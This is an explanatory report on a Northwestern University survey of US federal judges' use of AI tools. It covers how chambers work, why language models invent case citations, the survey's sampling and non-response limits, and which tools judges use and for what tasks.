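# How US federal judges use AI: the Northwestern University survey and the evidence around it

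## Federal judges, their staff and the AI tools open to them

Most of the US federal judges who answered a survey in December 2025 had used artificial intelligence in their judicial work at least once. Researchers at Northwestern University emailed a random sample of 502 judges and received 112 replies between 2 and 19 December. *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) reports that 38.4% of respondents had never used any of twelve listed AI tools on the job, so 61.6% had used at least one. The results became public on 30 March 2026, and the paper is dated April 2026.

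AI here means generative AI, which is software that writes text or makes other content in reply to a request. The survey named products instead of defining the term. Six were general-purpose chatbots: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity. The other six were legal AI tools: CoCounsel and Westlaw's AI research (both Thomson Reuters), Protégé or Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis), Vincent AI, Harvey and Legora. Westlaw and LexisNexis are established case-law databases, so many judges first came across a legal AI tool in a program they already used.

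### The four types of judge

District judges run the federal trial courts. They hear civil and criminal cases, supervise pretrial proceedings, decide which evidence to admit and sentence defendants. Appeals court judges usually sit in panels of three and decide whether the district court applied the law correctly. U.S. Courts' *Types of Federal Judges* explains that both are called "Article III judges" after the article of the Constitution that protects their tenure. They serve for life unless Congress impeaches and removes them.

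Magistrate and bankruptcy judges are officers of the district court, and other judges choose them for fixed terms. A magistrate judge issues warrants, sets bail, tries petty offences and, in most districts, handles motions before trial. If all the parties to a civil case consent, a magistrate judge can also try it and enter the final judgment. Without that consent, a magistrate judge who hears a motion that could end the case sends findings and a recommended result to the district judge, according to the *Law Clerk Handbook* (2020) from the Federal Judicial Center, the judiciary's research and education agency. Bankruptcy judges hear only bankruptcy matters. They have more cases than other trial judges and hold more hearings, at a faster pace.

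| Type of judge | Who chooses them | Term | Number in the survey's population |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Court of appeals | President nominates, Senate confirms | Life | 177 |
| District | President nominates, Senate confirms | Life | 630 |
| Magistrate | Majority of the court's district judges | 8 years, renewable | 612 |
| Bankruptcy | Majority of the circuit's court of appeals judges | 14 years, renewable | 319 |

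The counts come from Jaitley and colleagues and cover judges in active service in August 2025. The district figure includes a few judges of the territorial courts in Guam, the Northern Mariana Islands and the Virgin Islands, who serve ten-year terms. The survey left out Supreme Court justices and judges on senior status, a form of semi-retirement.

### One motion, from the filings to the signed order

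A judge's office, called chambers, usually includes law clerks and a judicial assistant, and sometimes interns. Law clerks are lawyers, often recent graduates, who research and draft for the judge. No statute lists their duties, and the Federal Judicial Center warns new clerks that no two judges use them in exactly the same way. A few judges have no law clerks, and one who answered the survey had nobody else in chambers.

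Suppose a warehouse company dismisses a 61-year-old supervisor, who sues in a district court for age discrimination. The company moves for summary judgment, asking the judge to decide the case in its favour without a trial. Its lawyers file a brief and a stack of exhibits, made up of deposition transcripts, emails and personnel records. The supervisor's lawyer files an opposing brief with more exhibits.

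In many chambers a law clerk reads all this first. Parties tend to present the facts incompletely or with a slant, so the clerk compares the two versions and checks both against the exhibits. An AI tool could first be used at this stage. *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings* (Wu, 2026) reports that Xavier Rodriguez, a district judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey paper, has a tool build a timeline from the filings. For an age discrimination case, he described uploading the whole summary judgment record and asking the tool to pick out statements that appear discriminatory.

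Next, the clerk does legal research. This means looking up the cases the lawyers cited, checking that they are relevant and accurately cited, and searching for controlling precedents that both sides missed. A chatbot or a legal AI tool can list cases or explain an unfamiliar area of law much faster than a clerk can.

The clerk then writes a memo to the judge. It typically identifies the motion, recommends a result, works through the arguments and the legal standard, and sets out the facts with the source of each. Some judges want a memo on every motion, others only on certain kinds. If there is a hearing, the judge may also want a bench memo, often just a page or two, that flags what the lawyers need to clarify. An AI tool could write either document or suggest questions for the hearing.

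Only the judge may decide a motion, no matter how much of the ruling the clerk writes. Some rulings are one word, "Granted" or "Denied", but a summary judgment ruling can be as long as an opinion after a full trial. It may also pass between judge and clerk several times. Georgetown Law's *In Chambers Effective Writing Tips for the Judicial Interns and Law Clerks* (2025) describes a process in which the clerk outlines the opinion, the judge comments on the outline, and the clerk then writes a draft. An AI tool could write the first draft or edit a later one. Rodriguez sometimes has AI draft a ruling in an area of law he knows well, after he has decided the outcome.

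Before the judge signs an order, someone checks its citations. The Federal Judicial Center recommends a clerk who did not write the draft, because a new reader catches more mistakes. That clerk confirms the case names, volumes and page numbers, and checks that each case supports the point it is cited for. The judge then signs the order, and it goes into the court's official record.

A judge who signs an order is responsible for all the work behind it, including work the judge did not see. A clerk can put a question to a chatbot and paste the answer into a memo, and the judge will see only the memo. Several judges in the survey wrote that they did not know whether their staff used AI, or gave answers that suggested as much. Two federal judges explained errors in orders they issued in 2025 by saying that a clerk in one chambers and an intern in the other had used AI.

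### Why a language model can invent a case

Each of these tools uses a large language model, a program that has learned patterns from an enormous body of text. The model produces a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the request and the reply so far. This process doesn't include looking up cases. When the model produces a real citation, it does so because it learned that case well enough in training. A false statement that looks like a fact is called a hallucination.

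*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces hallucinations to two stages of training. In the first stage, the model learns to imitate text, and it does well where the text follows a pattern. Models rarely misspell words because spelling follows patterns, but they can't work out one person's birthday from other people's. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model at the time, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

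They also put a lower limit on such errors. Take a pile of statements, half of them true and half of them random falsehoods, and sort it by counting a statement as true whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Some share of the pile will end up on the wrong side. Kalai and colleagues prove that, when the model writes statements of its own, roughly

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

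provided that there are many more wrong answers than right ones and that the model's probabilities are reasonably well calibrated. For a birthday that never appeared in the training text, sorting is little better than tossing a coin, so nearly every date the model writes will be wrong. A related result covers rare facts. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model fresh from this stage should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. A model that replies "I don't know" escapes the limit.

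Case citations seem poorly suited to this kind of learning. Their form (two parties, a volume, a reporter, a page, a court, a year) is rigid and therefore easy to imitate, but the page number for any given case is arbitrary. A model may well cite a landmark decision correctly because it appears thousands of times in legal writing, but an obscure trial court ruling might appear once or never. When asked for authority on a narrow point, a model can produce a correctly formatted citation to a case that doesn't exist. One judge in the survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, had an AI tool write one on the same question. Of the 11 cases in the AI version, 10 were fake. The judge did not know which tool it was, so the story is weak evidence about any particular product.

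The second stage of training is supposed to correct such habits, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right therefore earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so developers who tune for high scores end up with models that guess. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) identifies another pressure on models, which is that the people who rate answers during training tend to prefer answers that agree with them. This matters in law because a clerk may well ask for cases that support a given position.

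Researchers have not settled how far better training can reduce hallucination. One proof shows that every language model will hallucinate on some possible inputs, but it does not establish how often models do so on the questions law clerks ask. Evidence also suggests that larger models carry usable signals of their own uncertainty. Developers have released newer models since the judges answered in December 2025, but the argument about guessing still applies as long as developers keep grading models the same way.

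### What retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Legal AI tools try to avoid inventing cases by searching before they write, a method known as retrieval. When a clerk types a question, the tool searches a database of real court opinions and statutes, selects the passages that seem most relevant, and gives them to the language model with the question. The model then writes an answer from those passages, usually with links to the sources. Because the citations come from the database rather than from what the model learned in training, far fewer should be fictitious.

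The model can still misdescribe what it finds. Jaitley and colleagues likewise say that access to real cases lets the legal tools reduce the risk of fake ones, but that errors such as a bad summary of a holding (the point of law that a case decided) are harder to eliminate. Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis includes models with search and retrieval. They also give a small demonstration that a model can misread text it has been given. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials.

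In the supervisor's case, the clerk might want to know whether one remark by a manager about the supervisor's age is enough to get the case to a jury. A chatbot that works from its training alone might answer yes and cite an opinion that no court wrote. Suppose a legal AI tool instead finds a real opinion about a similar remark. The court spent two pages on the employee's argument that the remark was enough, then rejected it because the manager who made the remark had no part in the dismissal. If the tool's summary presents that argument as the ruling, the clerk will think the court held the opposite of what it did, even though the case name is correct and the link works.

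A misdescribed case is harder to catch than an invented one, because looking it up will confirm that it exists, and only a person who reads the opinion will notice the error. The Federal Judicial Center's advice to clerks, to read opinions in full and to separate the holding from the court's other remarks, predates these tools and is still the right check, though following it takes up some of the time the tools save. A 2024 Stanford study that Wu cites found mistakes in 17 to 33 percent of queries to legal AI tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters. Both companies say their products have improved significantly since.

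The survey's two categories of tools overlap. Some general-purpose chatbots also search before they answer, though usually on the open web rather than in a curated legal database. One judge relayed a law clerk's rule of using only AI that cites its sources. The clerk's example was Gemini, which the survey counts as a general tool.

Confidentiality is another reason to prefer the legal products. Law clerks owe their judge complete confidentiality about cases, and text typed into a public chatbot leaves the court's control. One judge who encourages AI in chambers allows it only in Westlaw or Lexis, so that court documents do not reach the general public.

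Many judges could not freely choose their AI tools in December 2025. One wrote that approved AI tools in the judiciary were "basically nil". Another was waiting for the end of a pilot programme that gave access only to certain judges and districts. A third wanted to use the AI features of Lexis or Westlaw because "I can trust them to find real cases", but did not yet have permission. Wu reports that by April 2026 legal research companies had contracts to provide AI tools to the federal judiciary.

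## How the survey was done and how far it represents all federal judges

No definitive list of federal judges exists, so Jaitley and colleagues compiled one from which to draw a random sample. They took the names of bankruptcy judges from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics, and checked them against the courts' websites. They took the names of magistrate judges from the *Almanac of the Federal Judiciary*, a commercial directory, and those of district and appeals judges from the Federal Judicial Center's biographical directory. After they removed judges who had left active service and added the territorial judges by hand, the list had 1,738 names as of August 2025.

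The researchers left out Supreme Court justices, senior judges and the Court of International Trade, which has too few judges to give a meaningful result. They also left out most of the specialised courts that Congress created outside Article III, such as the Tax Court. The senior judges are probably the most important omission, since they still hear cases and are older than their active colleagues. The survey also did not cover state courts, where most American judges sit.

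### From 502 invitations to 112 replies

The researchers had the time and money to survey about 500 judges, or roughly 29% of the list. They drew a stratified random sample, randomly selecting that share of each of the four types of judge so that the sample kept the list's proportions. They gave each judge a random number between 0 and 1 and chose those with the highest numbers within each type until they had enough. One judge they drew had left the bench, so they replaced that judge with the next one of the same type.

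On 1 December 2025 the researchers emailed the 502 judges to say that a survey was coming, because earlier research suggests that advance notice raises response rates. They sent the survey about 24 hours later, with reminders after one week, after two weeks, and on the day before it closed on 19 December. The questionnaire had multiple-choice and open questions and was meant to take about five minutes.

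Of the 112 replies, 100 were complete, and eight more were complete except for a final field that failed for technical reasons. The other four were emails from judges who wrote that they did not use AI in their work and answered no other questions. The researchers counted those four among the judges who had never used a listed tool.

| Type of judge | Selected | Replies | Response rate | Margin of error at 50% |
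| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bankruptcy | 92 | 31 | 33.7% | ±16.7 points |
| District | 182 | 43 | 23.6% | ±14.4 points |
| Magistrate | 177 | 32 | 18.1% | ±16.9 points |
| Court of appeals | 51 | 6 | 11.8% | ±39.4 points |
| All | 502 | 112 | 22.3% | ±9.0 points |

The preprint of 26 March 2026 gives these response rates correctly in its methods section but swaps the district and magistrate figures in its limitations section. The counts confirm the rates in the methods section, since 43 of 182 is 23.6% and 32 of 177 is 18.1%.

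The Northwestern survey drew federal judges at random. Daniel Linna, the law professor who led the project with the computer scientist V.S. Subrahmanian, says in Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* that it is the first study of AI use to do so, as far as the team knows. Surveys of judges are easy to dismiss without random selection. In October 2025, for example, the New York Times reported that more than three dozen federal judges had told it that the Supreme Court's emergency orders left them confused. *Do Federal Judges Believe We Are in the Midst of a "Judicial Crisis"?* (2025), a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, called that survey "selective". Random selection kept Linna and Subrahmanian's team from picking judges who seemed likely to give an interesting answer, though the judges could still choose whether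 to respond.

### The margin of error, step by step

Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of error of plus or minus 9.0 percentage points at a 95% confidence level. That figure applies to a question on which the judges split 50–50, where the margin is widest. Calculated the same way, the margin is slightly smaller for the main finding, that 69 of 112 judges (61.6%) had used at least one AI tool.

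First, multiply the share who said yes by the share who said no, divide by the number of replies, and take the square root:

√(0.616 × 0.384 ÷ 112) ≈ 0.046

This is the standard error, about 4.6 points. It measures how far a random sample of 112 typically lands from the true figure. The formula assumes an enormous population, but there were only 1,738 judges, and a sample that takes in a noticeable part of the population is a little more precise. The correction for this is

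√((1,738 − 112) ÷ (1,738 − 1)) ≈ 0.968

which brings the standard error down to about 4.4 points. Finally, multiply by 1.96, because about 95% of random samples land within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. The margin comes out at 8.7 points, for a range of roughly 53% to 70%.

This range covers only the error that comes from random selection. It is calculated as if a computer had picked the 112 judges at random from the list of 1,738, but the computer picked 502, and 390 of them did not reply. Had all 502 answered, the margin of error at 50% would have been about 3.7 points, and it would have had its usual meaning. Because only 112 chose to reply, the true figure could lie outside the range even if the 502 were typical of all the judges on the list.

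The margins of error for each type of judge are too wide to tell reliably which types use AI more. For example, 64.5% of the bankruptcy judges who replied had used a listed tool, compared with 53.5% of the district judges, but the margin of error on that 11-point difference is about 22 points.

### Correcting for the mix of judges

The survey invited the four types of judge in proportion to their numbers, but they replied at different rates. Bankruptcy judges make up 18% of the list but 28% of the replies, and appeals judges make up 10% of the list but 5% of the replies. If some types use AI more than others, the imbalance could have shifted the headline figure.

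Jaitley and colleagues did not reweight their result, but their published percentages are enough to do it. They imply that 20 of the 31 bankruptcy judges had used a tool, as had 20 of the 32 magistrate judges and 23 of the 43 district judges. Those numbers add up to 63. Since 69 judges in all had used a tool, the other six must be the appeals judges, every one of whom had used at least one. Weighting each type by its true number gives

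(0.645 × 319 + 0.625 × 612 + 0.535 × 630 + 1.00 × 177) ÷ 1,738 ≈ 0.63

The corrected figure, 63%, is close to the original 61.6%, but it uses six appeals judges to represent 177, and the researchers call the appeals results anecdotal. If appeals judges are excluded from both the replies and the population, the share falls to 59%. The margin of error is about nine points, so the low end of the range is about 50%.

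The uneven mix of judges is a small problem. Even if none of the 177 appeals judges had ever used a listed tool, and the other types of judge used them at the rates the survey found, the overall share who had used one would still be 53%. The judges of every type who did not reply are a much larger problem.

### The 390 judges who did not reply

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not. Of the 502 judges in the sample, 390 did not respond. The share of the sample that had used a listed tool could therefore be anywhere from 13.7% (69 of 502), if none of those 390 had used one, to 91.4% (459 of 502), if all of them had. The paper does not include this calculation.

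Neither extreme is believable, but the range between them shows how much the result depends on assumptions about the judges who didn't respond. The survey found 69 judges who had used an AI tool, so at least 182 of the 390 who didn't respond (about 47%) would also have to be users for the total to reach 251, half of the sample of 502.

Judges who had used AI would no longer be a majority of the whole sample if those who didn't answer the survey were about 15 percentage points less likely to have used it than those who did. A gap of that size is plausible, because judges could read on the survey's opening page that it was about "the use of artificial intelligence (AI) tools in the judiciary". If the judges who didn't answer used AI at half the rate of those who did, the share for the whole sample would be about 38%.

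One reason to expect a gap in that direction is that judges who use AI have more to report and are probably more curious about the results. The four judges who sent an email instead of filling in the questionnaire also seem to have thought that a survey about AI tools didn't apply to judges who used none, and others who thought the same may have deleted the invitation. Four emails are weak evidence, but they are the only direct evidence of how non-users reacted to the invitation.

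Jaitley and colleagues also raise the opposite possibility, that judges who use AI may have skipped the survey because they did not want to reveal what they did. Respondents had to give an email address, which the researchers used to check for duplicates. The researchers promised to keep answers confidential, but they could still identify who had responded. After the public criticism of the two judges whose 2025 orders contained AI errors, a judge with something to hide might well have skipped the survey.

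Judges with strong views on either side may also have been more likely to respond. LawNext, a legal technology news site, reports that about 43% of respondents were optimistic about AI in the judiciary, about 42% were concerned and only 14.8% were neutral, which slightly supports this possibility. The nearly even split suggests that the replies did not come mainly from enthusiasts. AI users could still be overrepresented, because a judge can use these tools and worry about them.

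One common check is to compare people who answered at once with people who answered only after a reminder, on the theory that late repliers resemble those who never reply. The survey's three reminders made it well suited to this check, but the paper does not break down the answers by date. A two-question follow-up to some of the judges who did not respond would have helped even more. Without either check, the best reading is that a majority of active federal judges had probably used one of these tools by December 2025, and that the true share may well be lower than 61.6%.

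### Whether judges would admit to using AI

People also adjust their answers to look good, which is called social desirability bias. Answers about AI use seem prone to it. Ling, Kale and Imas (2026) note in *Underreporting of AI use* that self-reported estimates of AI use in the same setting can differ by up to 40 percentage points. They asked 338 university students about their own AI use and their peers' use, because people may be franker about others than about themselves. The two sets of answers differed significantly, and the researchers conclude that students under-report their own use.

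Judges' answers may be biased differently from students', since people can also overstate their AI use. In Chicago Booth Review's *Why Students Lie About Using AI*, an interviewer suggested that employees might exaggerate their use where employers want them to adopt AI, and Alex Imas agreed that the setting matters. Jaitley and colleagues also mention both overstating and understating. A judge might understate AI use to protect the traditions of the bench, or overstate it to seem modern.

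Federal judges in December 2025 seem more likely to have understated their use of AI than to have overstated it. One respondent wrote that publishing an opinion with invented citations would mean having "to give serious consideration to resigning". Another had stopped exploring AI because of other judges' recent errors. With such concerns, a judge had little to gain by claiming to use ChatGPT. If judges did understate their use, the survey's figures are too low for the 112 who responded, while non-response probably makes them too high for the judiciary as a whole. The two errors could partly cancel out, but nobody has measured either.

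The survey did ask judges about other people in their chambers, which is a little like the method used on the students. Judges reported somewhat more AI use by their staff than by themselves. The difference is poor evidence that judges were embarrassed to admit their own use, because several people may work in one chambers, their work differs from the judge's, and some judges don't know what their clerks do with AI.

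A list experiment is another way to measure sensitive behaviour. Researchers show people several statements and ask only how many are true of them, so nobody has to admit to any particular one. A randomly chosen group gets a list that includes the sensitive statement, and the rest get the list without it. The difference between the two groups' average counts estimates the share of people the statement describes. In July 2026, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues used a double version of this method to study whether paid survey-takers had used AI to help complete a study (*AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, 2026). They gave lists to 1,996 people and asked another 504 directly.

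With 112 judges, the difference between the averages would have been far too noisy to use. Such techniques also sometimes confuse people or make a question seem more sensitive than it did before, according to *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on this bias. For a group as small as the federal judiciary, an anonymous questionnaire would have been the simpler remedy, but it would have ruled out the check for duplicates.

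### What counted as AI

Jaitley and colleagues chose not to define artificial intelligence. This matters less than it might seem for the headline figure, which comes from a question that listed twelve products by name and asked judges how often they used each one at work. Judges could answer that question without a definition of AI.

Some cases were still unclear. One judge occasionally runs a Google search and looks at Gemini's answer "when it pops up", which another judge might not count as using Gemini. The list also missed some tools, such as Speechify, a text-to-speech product that one respondent used every week. Judges had a space to name other products, but the researchers expect people to report less when they have to think of the product themselves.

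Later questions were worded more loosely and could be interpreted in more ways. One judge asked whether text prediction counted. Another, asked to describe other uses of AI, named WestCheck, a citation checker that is older than today's chatbots. On a separate question about tasks, about half of the judges chose "I don't use AI in my work", which conflicts with the finding that 38.4% had never used a listed tool.

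The 61.6% also includes any use of AI, however slight, so a judge who reported using a tool "rarely" counts the same as one who uses it every day. The figure therefore measures how many judges have used AI at work at all, but not how much judicial work involves it.

### Who ran the survey and who paid for it

Xavier Rodriguez, one of the paper's five authors, is among the best-known users of AI on the federal bench. According to Axios' *May (A)I approach the bench?* (2026), he also helped found the Judicial AI Consortium, which teaches judges about the technology. The other founders are Maritza Braswell, a federal magistrate judge in Colorado, and Scott Schlegel, a state appeals judge in Louisiana. Rodriguez therefore had a public position on the subject before the results came in.

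Only the Northwestern team had access to the survey software and the raw answers. Rodriguez and the outside collaborators received tables, charts and individual answers stripped of identifying details. This protected the judges who replied, who might not have wanted a colleague to read their views under their names. The questionnaire's opening page named Linna, Subrahmanian and the New York City Bar Association but not Rodriguez.

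A co-author can still influence which questions a survey asks and how the paper describes the answers. Readers can partly check for this, because the appendix reproduces the questionnaire and the paper prints many of the judges' comments, including hostile ones. The paper also describes the results with restraint, calling AI "not yet a routine, embedded part of most judges' decision-making processes", a point an advocate would be unlikely to stress. Rodriguez's involvement is a reason to read the interpretation with some care, but not a particular reason to doubt the counts.

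The two professors, Linna and Subrahmanian, also have a mild interest in one of the paper's conclusions, that judges need more training in AI. Northwestern Engineering notes that they run training sessions and workshops for judges and plan to continue them. This interest has little bearing on how many judges selected Westlaw in the survey.

The City Bar took part through a task force of about 250 people, and Rodriguez serves on the task force's subcommittee on AI in the judiciary. *Federal Judges Are Split on AI Use* (2026), a notice from the New York law firm Paul, Weiss, credits the firm's associate Harut Minasian, who co-chairs that subcommittee, with co-leading the survey. The preprint lists Minasian as a former law clerk in the Western District of Texas, the court where Rodriguez sits. Northwestern's Law and Technology Initiative and the Northwestern Security & AI Lab supported the research.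 The acknowledgements list no maker of AI tools among the supporters.

### From "responding judges" to "federal judges"

Northwestern's announcement attributed the figure to "judges who responded" and the paper's summary to "responding judges", but several news organisations dropped the qualifier. For example, Reuters reported on 30 March that 60% of federal judges "are using at least one AI tool". The aggregator Ground News preserves the Reuters headline and opening sentence in *Majority of US federal judges are using AI, study finds* (2026).

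That wording extends a result about 112 people to the whole judiciary and changes "have used" to "are using". The second change is harder to defend, because most of the respondents were not using AI regularly. Only 42% used any listed tool at least once a month.

Other outlets repeated the claim. PYMNTS's *Study Finds 60% of Federal Judges Incorporate AI in Court Work* (2026) summarised the Reuters story the next day and repeated the researchers' view that the sample was large enough to identify broader trends. It also noted that Reuters belongs to Thomson Reuters, which makes some of the tools in the survey. Thomsen (2026), in *Most Federal Judges Have Used AI for Court Work, Study Finds*, got the tense right but wrote that over 60% "of federal judges" had used a tool. The article also reported that only six appellate judges had answered and that Rodriguez was a co-author, which is more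 than most short reports disclosed.

Some headlines were broader than the text below them. Law360's *Majority Of Federal Judges Using AI For Work, Study Says* opened with the narrower statement that the figure covers judges "surveyed by Northwestern University researchers". Even "surveyed" is slightly loose, because the researchers surveyed 502 judges and 112 responded. LawNext began with a broad claim about federal judges but then attributed the 61.6% to responding judges and gave the nine-point margin of error. ABA Journal's *AI use by federal judges is broad but infrequent, new study shows* included the words "who responded" in its first sentence.

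Linna argues that a random sample gives "a good foundation for extrapolating" to all federal judges, subject to the limits of any survey. It is a better foundation than a poll of volunteers at a conference, but extrapolating from these replies also assumes that the judges who did not reply were not very different from those who did. The broad headlines may turn out to be true, but readers who see only "60% of federal judges" cannot tell that the figure depends on this assumption.

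Publications were still citing the figures in July 2026. Axios cited "60% of 112 judges surveyed", and *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper on how far lawyers and courts should rely on legal AI, attributed the result to "112 responding federal judges". Both stated the small sample size, but the answers were by then seven months old. Legal research companies now have contracts to supply the federal judiciary, so the share of judges who have used AI at work has probably risen.

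## How often judges use AI, which tools and for what tasks

Of the 112 judges who replied, 6 (5.4%) used at least one of the listed AI tools daily, 19 (17.0%) weekly, 22 (19.6%) monthly and 22 (19.6%) rarely. The other 43 (38.4%) never used any of them at work. The 25 daily and weekly users were 22% of the judges who replied and 36% of the 69 who used any tool.

Jaitley and colleagues asked about each of the twelve tools separately, then classed each judge by how often they used their most-used tool. A judge who used Westlaw's AI every week and ChatGPT occasionally counts as a weekly user. The 69 users had an average of 2.2 tools each, so this method can understate total use. A judge who used three tools about once a month each counts as a monthly user, even if that judge used AI most weeks.

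The questionnaire did not define "rarely", which could cover both a judge who consults a chatbot several times a year and one who tried it once. The question was also in the present tense ("How frequently do you use..."), so a judge who had tried a tool and given it up might have answered "never". The share of respondents who had ever used one of these tools could therefore be slightly higher than 61.6%.

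How often judges use AI is also a poor measure of how much they rely on it. A judge who runs one quick search each morning may rely on AI less than one who uses it once a month to summarise a long trial transcript. The survey had no questions about how many cases AI was used in or how much of the work it did.

### Which tools judges use

Westlaw's AI research tool was the most widely used, followed by ChatGPT. The counts below come from the percentages Jaitley and colleagues give for each tool.

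| Tool | Kind | Daily | Weekly | Monthly | Rarely | Any use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Westlaw's AI research | Legal | 6 | 9 | 13 | 15 | 43 (38.4%) |
| ChatGPT | General | 0 | 5 | 8 | 19 | 32 (28.6%) |
| CoCounsel | Legal | 2 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 23 (20.5%) |
| Copilot | General | 0 | 3 | 2 | 12 | 17 (15.2%) |
| Gemini | General | 1 | 2 | 4 | 10 | 17 (15.2%) |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI | Legal | 0 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 9 (8.0%) |
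| Grok | General | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 (4.5%) |
| Perplexity | General | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 (2.7%) |
| Claude | General | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Vincent AI | Legal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 (0.9%) |
| Harvey | Legal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Legora | Legal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

It is a coincidence that 38.4% of judges used Westlaw's AI and 38.4% used nothing on the list.

The gap between Westlaw and ChatGPT is wider among regular users. About two thirds of the judges who used Westlaw's AI did so at least monthly (28 of 43), compared with two fifths of those who used ChatGPT (13 of 32). Six judges used some tool every day and six used Westlaw's AI every day, so they must be the same six. Only one of them also used a general-purpose chatbot (Gemini) daily.

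Some judges nevertheless relied mainly on chatbots. LawNext's *Survey Finds Majority of Federal Judges Have Used AI in Their Work* (2026) reports that 5.4% of judges used a legal AI tool daily and 9.8% weekly, while 0.9% used a general-purpose chatbot daily and 9.8% weekly. That makes 17 judges who used legal tools at least weekly and 12 who used chatbots that often. Only 25 judges used either at least weekly, so four must have used both that often. The other eight weekly chatbot users used legal tools less often or not at all.

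Jaitley and colleagues suggest that judges prefer the legal tools because they know the vendors and consider the products more reliable. Availability could also explain much of the pattern. In April 2025 the Administrative Office, which handles administration for the federal courts, signed a contract covering Westlaw with CoCounsel. Thomson Reuters' *Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel, Practical Law, and CoCounsel to be provided* (2025) says that the contract "provides options" for more than 25,000 legal professionals in the judiciary to get access. Those options don't guarantee access, and eight months later several judges said in the survey that they still had no approved AI tools. Another wrote that nobody else in chambers had access.

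This may be partly because each court runs its own technology. In Law360's *How 3 Courts Are Approaching AI Adoption*, Rodriguez, the survey's co-author, says that the 94 federal districts have "basically 94 independent IT departments". The survey didn't cover which tools judges could use, so its results can't separate what judges preferred from what their courts supplied. Law360 noted that no judge used Harvey, although investors had just valued the company at $11 billion. A judge with no access to Harvey would have answered "never", as would a judge who had tried it and disliked it.

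The split between Westlaw's AI and CoCounsel is also uncertain, because the product in Thomson Reuters' contract is called Westlaw Precision with CoCounsel. Judges who used AI inside Westlaw could reasonably have selected either name or both.

Judges may have moved further towards legal AI products since the survey. Katherine Forrest, a retired federal judge who now co-chairs a law firm's AI group, told Law360 that judges still exploring public tools such as ChatGPT were, in her impression, "a minority, and it's shrinking". ChatGPT users were already a minority in December 2025, and nobody has published figures showing whether their number has since fallen.

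If judges are moving away from general models, they may be giving up some capability. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) compared Westlaw's tool for surveying state laws with Claude Fable 5, a general-purpose model released in June 2026, on a question about open meetings laws in ten states. For Pennsylvania, the Westlaw tool analysed a law on municipal pensions instead, and for Tennessee it gave no answer. Claude also made mistakes, but its answer was more complete and accurate for at least seven of the ten states. The comparison used a single query, and Ho and Martin are not neutral, because they want the courts to set up a secure platform for testing general models. Still, a judge who chose legal tools in 2025 because they seemed more reliable would have reason to check again.

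### Differences between types of judge

The percentages for each type of judge look quite different from one another until one sees how few people are behind them.

| Type of judge | Replies | Daily | Weekly | Monthly or rarely | Never |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bankruptcy | 31 | 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Magistrate | 32 | 4 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| District | 43 | 1 | 5 | 17 | 20 |
| Court of appeals | 6 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

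The appeals figures are what remains after subtracting the other three types from the totals.

Jaitley and colleagues point out that 12.5% of magistrate judges used AI daily, a much higher share than of bankruptcy judges (3.2%) or district judges (2.3%). These percentages represent four magistrate judges, one bankruptcy judge and one district judge. If two of the four magistrate judges had answered "weekly" instead, most of the difference would have disappeared.

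Bankruptcy judges were the most likely to use AI at least weekly (32%), followed by magistrate judges (22%) and district judges (14%). The 18-point gap between bankruptcy and district judges has a margin of error of about 19 points, so it could be due to chance. It could also be real, since bankruptcy judges have heavier caseloads and time-saving tools may appeal to them more, but a larger survey would have to confirm it.

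### What judges use AI for

A separate question listed fourteen tasks and asked judges to select every one for which they used AI. They could also choose "Other" or "I don't use AI in my work". The 110 judges who answered gave these replies, leaving out four of the less common tasks:

| Task | Judges | Share of 110 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conduct legal research | 33 | 30.0% |
| Review documents | 17 | 15.5% |
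| Summarise text or audio | 8 | 7.3% |
| Draft documents not filed in cases | 8 | 7.3% |
| Prepare case timelines | 6 | 5.5% |
| Edit documents not filed in cases | 5 | 4.5% |
| Inform decisions | 5 | 4.5% |
| Edit documents filed in cases | 3 | 2.7% |
| Draft documents filed in cases | 2 | 1.8% |
| Make decisions | 2 | 1.8% |
| Other | 15 | 13.6% |
| "I don't use AI in my work" | 56 | 50.9% |

These percentages are shares of all the judges who answered, including those who use no AI. Law360 wrongly reported that 30% of "the judges who use the software" most often use it for research. Of the 54 judges who selected any task, 33 (61%) selected research.

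Most of those 54 used AI narrowly. More than half (28) selected a single task, and only nine selected four or more.

The 30% figure for legal research combines uses with very different risks. One judge uses AI "like a treatise" before the main research begins. Another uses it only for broad, open-ended questions, to help find the right authority. Other chambers use it for background on subjects such as controlled substances or investigative techniques, but never for specific case citations. An error in background material will often become apparent once the main research starts, whereas one in a list of controlling cases may go straight into a memo.

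Judges were much less willing to use AI on documents that go into the court record. Two used it to draft orders, opinions, judgments or jury instructions and three used it to edit them, while eight used it to draft letters, emails or articles. Rodriguez is therefore unusual. He told Wu he uses AI for timelines, which only six judges in the survey did, and he occasionally has it draft a ruling, which is even rarer.

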